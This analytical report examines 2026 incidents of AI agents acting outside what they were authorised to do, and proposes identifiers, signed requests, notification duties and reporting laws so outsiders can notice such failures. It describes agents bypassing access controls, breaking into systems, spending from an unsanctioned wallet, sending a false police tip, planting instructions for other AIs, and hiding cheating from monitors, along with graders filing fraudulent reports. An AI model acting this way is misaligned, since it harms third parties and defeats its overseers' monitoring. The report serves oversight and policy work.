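OpenAI responded to the criticism with a disclosure framework. It published its first six reports in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, dating from January to 6 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

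After a government website blocked an agent's first request, the agent got around the site's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI classed the case as critical but did not name the website, so someone who runs a similar site can't tell from the report whether to check its records.

In another, on 26 June, an agent paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. The wallet's owner might have seen the money leave, but would have had no obvious way to connect the payment with an OpenAI test.

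On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It covers agents that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get round limits on their web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations involved.

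Anthropic's earlier report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One break-in happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

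The table compares the four cases with the clearest public timelines.

| Case | Who noticed first | Delay | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 83 days until OpenAI emailed the agency | Nobody outside noticed |
| Philadelphia police, 18 July | The police received the tip, but only Anthropic knew its source | 81 days until Anthropic told the police | Nobody could tell that an AI agent had sent it |
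| GitHub project, 25 to 28 July | Very probably the maintainer, then AISI | At most 10 days until AISI contacted those affected | The maintainer could not identify the operator |
| German wiki, deletions under way by 19 June | The wiki's moderators | 77 days from 19 June until researchers published | Nobody publicly identified the operator until September |

The shortest delay came from AISI, a public body that was testing other organisations' models. An institute whose purpose is to find dangerous behaviour has more reason to publicise it than a company with a model to sell. But one case proves little, and AISI also had the advantage of an alarm that went off while the agents were still running.

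### Harm that arrives late or in small pieces

People harmed by an agent may also be poor witnesses because the harm reaches them much later. If the maintainer on GitHub had approved the malicious code, it could have reached everyone who installed the next version of the software. Those users might have had problems weeks later without connecting them to a code change in July or a test in Britain. AISI also found that the agent had planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

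Harm can also be too small for any one person to pursue. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that OpenAI's agents had searched the open web for exposed API keys (passcodes that let software use an online account) and then used them. The owner of one of these keys might see a little extra activity on the account, or none.

Suppose a shopping agent overcharges 100,000 people by 20 cents each. The total is $20,000, but hardly anyone will complain about 20 cents, and those who notice will probably assume they misread the price. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, would probably never detect the overcharge.

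### What oversight loses

Without outside records, analysts have no second list of incidents to compare with the company's, so they cannot estimate how many incidents are missing from both. The only original record of the Medicare breach is OpenAI's. Volunteers have started their own list for agents that post on public websites, but most of its entries lack a company's name, and OpenAI's reports sometimes lack the website's name. An analyst might therefore be unable to match entries for the same event.

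The public also loses an independent check on the company's account. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia confirmed that the security flaw was real, but that doesn't establish what the agent did with it. To find out, Services Australia would need its own server logs from June and would have to trust that the agent had not altered them.

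When the company doesn't name the affected organisation, outsiders have nobody to ask. The Philadelphia police could publicly give their own view of the delay, so readers didn't have to rely only on Anthropic's assessment.

Outsiders also have nothing like Austin's bus cameras to check whether a fix has worked. OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, strengthened its security and extended its monitoring. These measures are sensible, and the first should prevent several of the published cases from happening again. But if OpenAI publishes fewer incidents next year, readers won't know whether its agents behaved better or the company found or published a smaller share of what they did.

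### Whether logs can replace witnesses

A good counterargument is that agents keep better records than any witness could. A log can contain every command an agent ran and every message it sent, often with its written reasoning, which street video can't capture. In the cryptocurrency case, the log includes the model's reasoning about whether it had permission to use the wallet, followed by its conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned".

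Logs can also provide failure rates, which video clips can't. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found such actions in one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

The companies also found and published many of these incidents themselves. If OpenAI had not searched its old logs, Australia might never have learned about the Medicare breach. Companies that disclose embarrassing cases when the law does not require it deserve some credit, and heavy criticism could discourage further disclosures.

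But robotaxis keep detailed logs too. Cruise's logs showed the dragging within hours, yet the public did not hear about it for days. Whether logs can replace witnesses depends on who holds them, how much of them anyone reviews and who decides what to publish.

#### Who holds the logs

Outsiders usually see only what a company lets them see of its AI agents' actions. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI did not notice for a week (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response (Fortune, 2026).

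OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the logs, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack. People outside OpenAI could not have worked this out without the logs.

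The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. That is reassuring about what the researchers saw, but OpenAI had limited their remit to roughly the week of the attack. They did not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week.

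In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) criticised the company for dictating the terms of the audit. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access, so they have to consider how hard to press. Krueger did not allege that these researchers had held anything back. A bystander who films a Waymo is in an easier position because the company doesn't control access to the street.

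Logs may also become less informative, still recording an agent's commands but possibly not the reasons for them. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

#### Which activity anyone reviews

Nobody can read billions of runs, so companies search them with software, which can miss things. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three of the four break-ins. It missed the January break-in because that transcript was not included, and Anthropic found it later while gathering material for METR.

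Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which is decent evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A search that caught half of all such incidents would have a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴), and one that caught 80% would have a 41% chance. So the result makes a very poor search unlikely but is compatible with one that misses a fifth of serious cases. The four incidents also resembled one another, since all came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it began the wider search. The search might do worse with a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

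The reviewer can also share the faults of the model it reviews. When OpenAI's agent took the hospital data, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had got them. In the October incident on OpenAI's list, an automated grader itself misbehaved by trying to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

Monitoring has expanded since the summer. OpenAI says it now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which implies that some of it was not monitored before. Anthropic has built a tool that blocks an agent in real time if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, and has run automated monitors over recent tests of unreleased models (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). AISI said its general security monitoring caught the GitHub incident, but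 acknowledged that monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner.

These measures mostly concern agents that the companies and AISI run themselves. If someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer, the only log may be on that computer, and no AI company will review it.

#### Who decides what to publish

In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. No federal or state law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

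The EU's AI Act goes further and requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a body of the European Commission, within 15 days, or two days for the worst. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a wiki full of agents does not fit neatly into either category. The public also learns nothing from a report to a regulator unless the regulator publishes it.

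Companies sometimes have good reasons to leave details out. Anthropic said it had withheld names partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Publishing the address of a vulnerable government server would help attackers. That is a reason to omit a name for a few months, but it is a weaker one after the owner has repaired the server.

The victims may not want publicity either. In the Australian emails, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. A robotaxi company and a fire department often give competing accounts of a blocked street. But when an agent breaks into a government website, the AI company and the agency may both prefer to say little, and nobody else knows to ask about it.

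### Agents that users can watch

For some agents, the user is an outside witness. If an agent works in someone's email or shopping account, that person can see the message in the sent folder or the charge on the card statement. They can also trace the harm fairly easily, because they connected the agent and know which company supplies it. They can post a screenshot, much as a passenger can film a robotaxi from the back seat.

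Users can also be involved before harm occurs. OpenAI offers monitoring to developers who build agents on its models. The monitoring checks an agent's reasoning and actions in situations such as transferring sensitive data, and can stop the conversation. Because the check runs asynchronously and can miss problems, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. An approval request shows a person what the agent is about to do, information that no one in Philadelphia or Canberra had beforehand.

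Users are still limited witnesses. Many hand a task to an agent because they don't want to follow every step, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Users are more likely to notice when an agent deletes a folder than when it chooses a slightly worse insurance policy. If the agent harms somebody else, for instance by sending a misleading message, the recipient sees only the user's name. The agents in the Medicare, Philadelphia and GitHub cases worked for a developer or a tester, so there was no customer to check the account afterwards.

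## Ways to make AI agents' failures visible to outsiders

The Philadelphia police could read the false tip but could not tell that Anthropic's model had sent it, and Services Australia did not know that anything had happened. Several measures could make up for the lack of witnesses. Each addresses a different step in exposing a failure, so most of them achieve little alone.

### Identifiers for agents

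An agent identifier, like a number plate, lets a person who notices an action find out who is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses identifiers as one of three ways to follow what agents do, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An identifier's designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how much it reveals. An identifier on a bank payment, for example, might be visible only to the bank. It might show just that an agent made the payment, or point to a particular agent and a card listing the agent's tools, its test results, and the companies and user behind it.

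*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Investigators need more than the model's name, because an attacker may have hijacked one session while thousands of others with the same model behave normally. The ID would combine a unique code with other information, such as a list of earlier incidents or the name of the deployer (the organisation running the system).

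In one example from Chan and Kolt's team, a user's agent creates several more agents, which make scam calls through a telephone service. The service stores the ID of each new agent, and each ID links to the user's agent. When victims complain, the police can follow the links to the user. The team concedes that the police could probably find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, but it would take longer.

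An ID would have helped more on GitHub, where the maintainer was dealing with fake accounts. It would have needed to name both Anthropic, which made the model, and AISI, which ran the test. The deployer's systems would also have had to attach it, because an agent inventing identities could not be trusted to label itself.

If a person runs a downloadable model on their own computer, there may be nobody to attach an ID. Websites could demand one anyway, but Chan and colleagues recommend admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with restrictions on what they can do. They favour limited experiments in areas where agents can do the most damage, such as making large payments and contacting people.

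A false ID could be worse than none. If someone copies a genuine ID and attaches it to another agent, the ID's owner may be blamed for that agent's spam or cyberattack, so an ID should never be the only evidence of who is responsible. IDs also threaten privacy, because websites could use them to track a person's agent from site to site, as they do with cookies, and a government could force a deployer to reveal which user was behind an ID.

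### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is the closest thing to a working identifier. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, proposed the protocol in May 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adopted it in September 2026, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

The company running an agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request it sends to a website, and includes the address of the public key. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so it is harder to fake than the free-text label that browsers and bots have traditionally sent, which anyone can copy.

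*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, explains that a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and set up another.

The basic signature covers the name of the website and the address of the keys, but it doesn't cover what an agent types into a form either. An operator can add a code computed from the text, but the draft doesn't require it. Without that code, someone who intercepted a signed request could reuse the signature with different text until it expired, possibly a day later. If the police challenged a company over a tip, the company could reply that its agent had visited the site but written something else. The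 police could check that against the company's log, but they would again be depending on the company.

The website also has to check the signature when the request arrives and save the result. Companies are supposed to replace their keys regularly, so the right key may no longer be available when somebody asks about a request months later.

Signing is voluntary, and most web requests carry no signature. A car without a number plate attracts attention, but Meunier and Major write that a website's operator can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature. The request could come from a person, an old piece of software or an agent hiding its identity.

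To protect users, the draft recommends keys that represent a company or service rather than an individual. But a website may then be unable to tell one abusive user from everyone else using the same agent. Cloudflare pointed out that blocking a whole agent platform would also block honest people trying to order pizza. It suggests anonymous credentials, which can let a site limit one user's activity without learning who that user is. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes another approach, a "Hashed User ID", which is a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare's answer is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells services of this kind.

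### Which agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, few AI agents identified themselves to outsiders. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 leading agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI. Seven published stable labels and internet addresses that a website could check, while six used Chrome-like labels and addresses like those of ordinary users. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The index relied on documents rather than tests, so some agents may have identified themselves without their developers saying so.

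More companies began signing their agents' requests in 2026. Google signs some of its agent's requests and calls the system experimental, and Amazon's service for running agents signs browser traffic. Meta started signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October without announcing it. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed the signatures in web traffic and said the number of signed requests was still relatively small (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

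Segura's discovery also suggests that firms like DataDome and Cloudflare could serve as a new kind of witness. They stand between agents and many websites, and AI companies don't control their records. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites mostly respond to agents by denying them access, and that a few intermediaries enforce this for many sites. Such a firm could count how often each signed agent tried to get round a refusal, much as Austin's bus cameras applied one test to every passing vehicle. But these firms work for paying customers and have no duty to publish what they find.

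The same refusals give operators a reason not to sign. If websites turn away honestly labeled agents but admit ones disguised as Chrome, the disguise makes more commercial sense. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* recommends signatures because they would let small operators prove their identity without buying their own internet addresses. Signing will appeal to operators only if websites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

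When an agent sends no label, investigators can try to recognise it from the traces it leaves, as the volunteers did on the German wiki. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a framework for this "fingerprinting" that combines several layers of evidence. A fingerprint is a well-founded guess, not proof, and an operator can change the software that produces it.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. It therefore recommends controlling the action itself, with spending caps, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. A receipt would at least give the customer a record of what the agent had done.

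### Telling the people affected

Identifiers don't help if nobody notices an agent's action, so in those cases the company has to tell the people affected. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems between April and July 2026, and that two of the three had not detected it when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had started searching its transcripts only the week before. A company can therefore notify people quickly once it looks, but they may wait months for it to start looking.

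The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to an inbox for tips from the public. A better notice would go to a named security contact, ask for an acknowledgement, and list the times and internet addresses involved. The recipient could then check the company's account of the incident against its own server logs. It would have to do so soon, because many organisations delete such logs after a few weeks or months.

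Data breach laws already require companies to notify people in many cases when their personal information leaks. These laws don't cover failures like a false tip or 15,000 unwanted edits to a wiki, because those don't leak anyone's information.

Outsiders who notice a failure need somewhere to report it, even if they are not the company's customers. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had programmes for reporting security flaws. Those programmes are better suited to a researcher who has found a weakness in an agent than to a volunteer moderator whose website the agent is flooding with messages.

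*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that companies may be unable to see the downstream effects of their agents, even if they monitor the agents themselves. It proposes tools that would let people and other agents report incidents, and filters to keep spurious reports from overwhelming the system. An agent could report a malicious message within seconds. But agents' reports are less trustworthy when the agents may share the fault, and one of OpenAI's automated graders has tried to upload fraudulent reports.

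### What companies must report by law

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already require AI companies to report incidents to public authorities, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of "frontier" models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
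| What counts | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
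| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | An annual report from a new state office | Nothing, unless the authorities publish it |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No | Yes, since August 2025; the Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026 |

The EU has postponed its separate rules for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so those companies do not yet have to report under them.

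The American laws set a much higher threshold for harm than the federal order on robotaxi crashes, which requires a company to file a report even if its car only damages property, such as a garden gate. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach didn't kill or injure anyone, and its harm was far below that level.

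One part of SB 53 applies even if no harm has occurred. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The German wiki is the closest case to meeting this standard, because the agents there exchanged tips on hiding their cheating from human monitors. But OpenAI makes the first judgement on whether the standard is met, and it could argue that cheating on tests did not make a catastrophe more likely.

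The EU's definition is wider. An agent that took European patients' records could well breach laws protecting fundamental rights. But the definition would probably not cover the false tip or most of the other published cases.

The deadlines also start differently. A robotaxi company must report within five days of receiving notice from any source, even an unverified news report. California's law gives an AI developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident. If the Medicare breach had been reportable under that law, OpenAI's record of 12 August would have made a report due by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the law would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and that record.

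The public also gets far less information under these laws. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports every month, so a witness can look for the crash they saw. California exempts its AI incident reports from its public records law, and an anonymised summary will not help a moderator find out whether a company has reported the agents on the moderator's website. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but only about incidents that meet the same high threshold.

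### Outside investigators and employees

An outside investigator with access to a company's logs can check the company's account of what its AI agent did, which a bystander cannot do. Expecting such a check may also lead the company to search more thoroughly for failures itself. Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, only while compiling material for METR, SecurityWeek reported. METR had requested the material but had not yet examined anything.

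But the company usually decides which outsiders to invite and what they may examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Giving regulators a legal right of access would solve that. NHTSA can order Waymo to hand over video, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The American state laws do not give their agencies comparable access to a developer's logs.

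A company can also publish a log. Anthropic released the transcript of one incident after using it in a test. For the test, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Other researchers can now repeat the test or try different edits, but they can't tell from one transcript whether it is typical, because Anthropic chose it.

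Employees are better placed than any other witness because they have the logs, understand them, and know whose agent it is. But they may not be able to pass the information on safely. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging incident days before the public did, and the OpenAI employees who talked to Reuters about the wiki did not give their names.

SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about a danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer who found the Philadelphia transcript would not have had reasonable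 cause to believe either of those things. Other employment laws might protect that engineer, but someone deciding whether to risk their job would want to be more certain of protection.

The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous online channel for reporting them. The rules protect only people who report breaches of the law, so they don't cover reports of incidents that are embarrassing but legal.

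### Incident databases

Public databases record AI incidents so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors attach published reports, most of them news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

Such databases help preserve and compare cases, but they add few new ones. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) has an AI-generated summary of the break-ins at three organisations. The entry is dated 1 September, although Anthropic had disclosed those cases in late July, and it leaves out the January break-in, which Anthropic had not yet made public. The database therefore contained the company's first account of the incidents, as relayed by the press.

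This dependence on the news also distorts the totals, which reflect what companies disclose and what interests journalists as well as how agents behave. A company that publishes 19 incidents may get 19 entries and look less safe than a company that publishes none. Journalists are also more likely to write about a false murder tip than about hundreds of agents submitting nonsense to small businesses' contact forms.

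Incident databases would be much more useful if both companies and affected organisations could file entries. An analyst could then match the two sets of entries, if each entry gave the website, the time and some identifier for the agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which drew on input from 23 experts, says that a report on an agent security incident may need to cover the agent's memory, the tools it used, and how much autonomy it had and could have had. Those details would help another company judge whether its own agents might fail in the same way.

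### Replaying the false tip

According to Fortune, the form that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in on 18 July indicated that the sender might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The table shows how each measure, on its own, might have changed what happened.

| Measure | What the police would have known | What the public would have known |
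|---|---|---|
| Signed request, with the result shown beside the tip | That Anthropic was the likely source, as soon as someone opened the tip | Nothing until the police or Anthropic spoke |
| The same, plus an ID for the session | Also which session to ask Anthropic about | Nothing until the police or Anthropic spoke |
| Duty to notify those affected within 72 hours of discovery | The source, three days after Anthropic found the transcript | Nothing until the police or Anthropic spoke |
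| Complaint channel for non-customers | Nothing, because they did not know whom to complain to | Nothing |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act | Nothing, because the tip falls below the thresholds | Nothing |
| Outside investigator with access to the logs | The source, if the investigator found the transcript and told them | The case, if the investigator's report included it |
| Protection for employees | The source, if an employee had seen the transcript and reported it | The case, if the employee or the police made it public |
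| Incident database | Nothing before 7 October | An entry after the press coverage in October |

The police could have identified the tip's source in July only from the signature. For that to work, Anthropic would have had to sign traffic from an internal test as carefully as traffic from a product, and the police website would have had to check signatures and show the result to staff. Even then, a spam filter could have deleted the tip before anyone saw it. The police could not have solved the problem by rejecting unsigned tips, because a website for murder witnesses has to accept anonymous messages.

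An investigator who read one in every thousand transcripts at random would have had a one in a thousand chance of opening this one. Searching for forms submitted to real government websites would have been much more likely to find it, but only if the investigator had thought to look for them.

The measures work much better together. Suppose an officer opens the tip on Monday 20 July, sees Anthropic's name beside it and writes to the company's complaint address, quoting the session ID, and Anthropic finds the transcript that day. If a law modelled on the robotaxi order covered unauthorised actions by agents on other people's systems, the company would have to report the case by 25 July, and the regulator could publish it in August. The police would have learned where the tip came from 79 days sooner than they did, and other websites could have checked their forms for similar messages while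 the test was recent.

### Cost, secrecy and floods of reports

Such a law would need a lower threshold than SB 53, and companies could fairly object that it would produce too many reports to be useful. Anthropic's filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, while NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on driverless vehicles. But the filter looked only for signs of internet access, which isn't a failure, and the search ended with four serious break-ins. OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by October, which a regulator could read in a day or two.

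The numbers will rise as more people use agents, so the threshold still matters. A sensible rule would leave out mistakes that affect only the user who gave the instruction, and let a company file one report for many events with the same cause. The 15,000 edits to the German wiki would then need only one report. Because grouping events could hide the scale of a problem, the report should also state how many there were.

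Adding signatures to web requests is cheap for a company that already runs agents on its own servers, but reviewing millions of transcripts is expensive, and a small developer can't do it as thoroughly as OpenAI. Duties that grow with the size of the developer and the risk of the activity would solve much of this problem, and the American laws already apply mainly to the companies with the most powerful models.

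Confidentiality is harder, because an agent's logs can contain a customer's emails, medical questions or business plans. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing statistics when they are enough, removing names when investigators need individual records, and identifying people only when there is a compelling reason. A regulator could also withhold a few fields from each report, as NHTSA does with crash reports, and publish the rest, provided that includes the narrative of what happened.

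Reports could also help attackers. The experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned that a reporting system might leak data or become a target, and attackers would want a central file of every website an agent had broken into. The regulator could withhold the technical details until the website's owner had repaired the flaw, as security researchers commonly do, and then publish them. The company can keep the complete logs and produce them on request, so the regulator does not need to store them.

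The hardest objection to answer is that companies would have an incentive not to search their logs if they only had to report the incidents they discover. OpenAI faced criticism in Australia partly because it had gone back through its old runs and found the breach. To address the same problem with carmakers, Consumer Reports proposed requiring them to look for incidents wherever they have the technical means. For AI agents, that would mean companies have a legal duty to monitor them and to keep their logs long enough for someone else to check.
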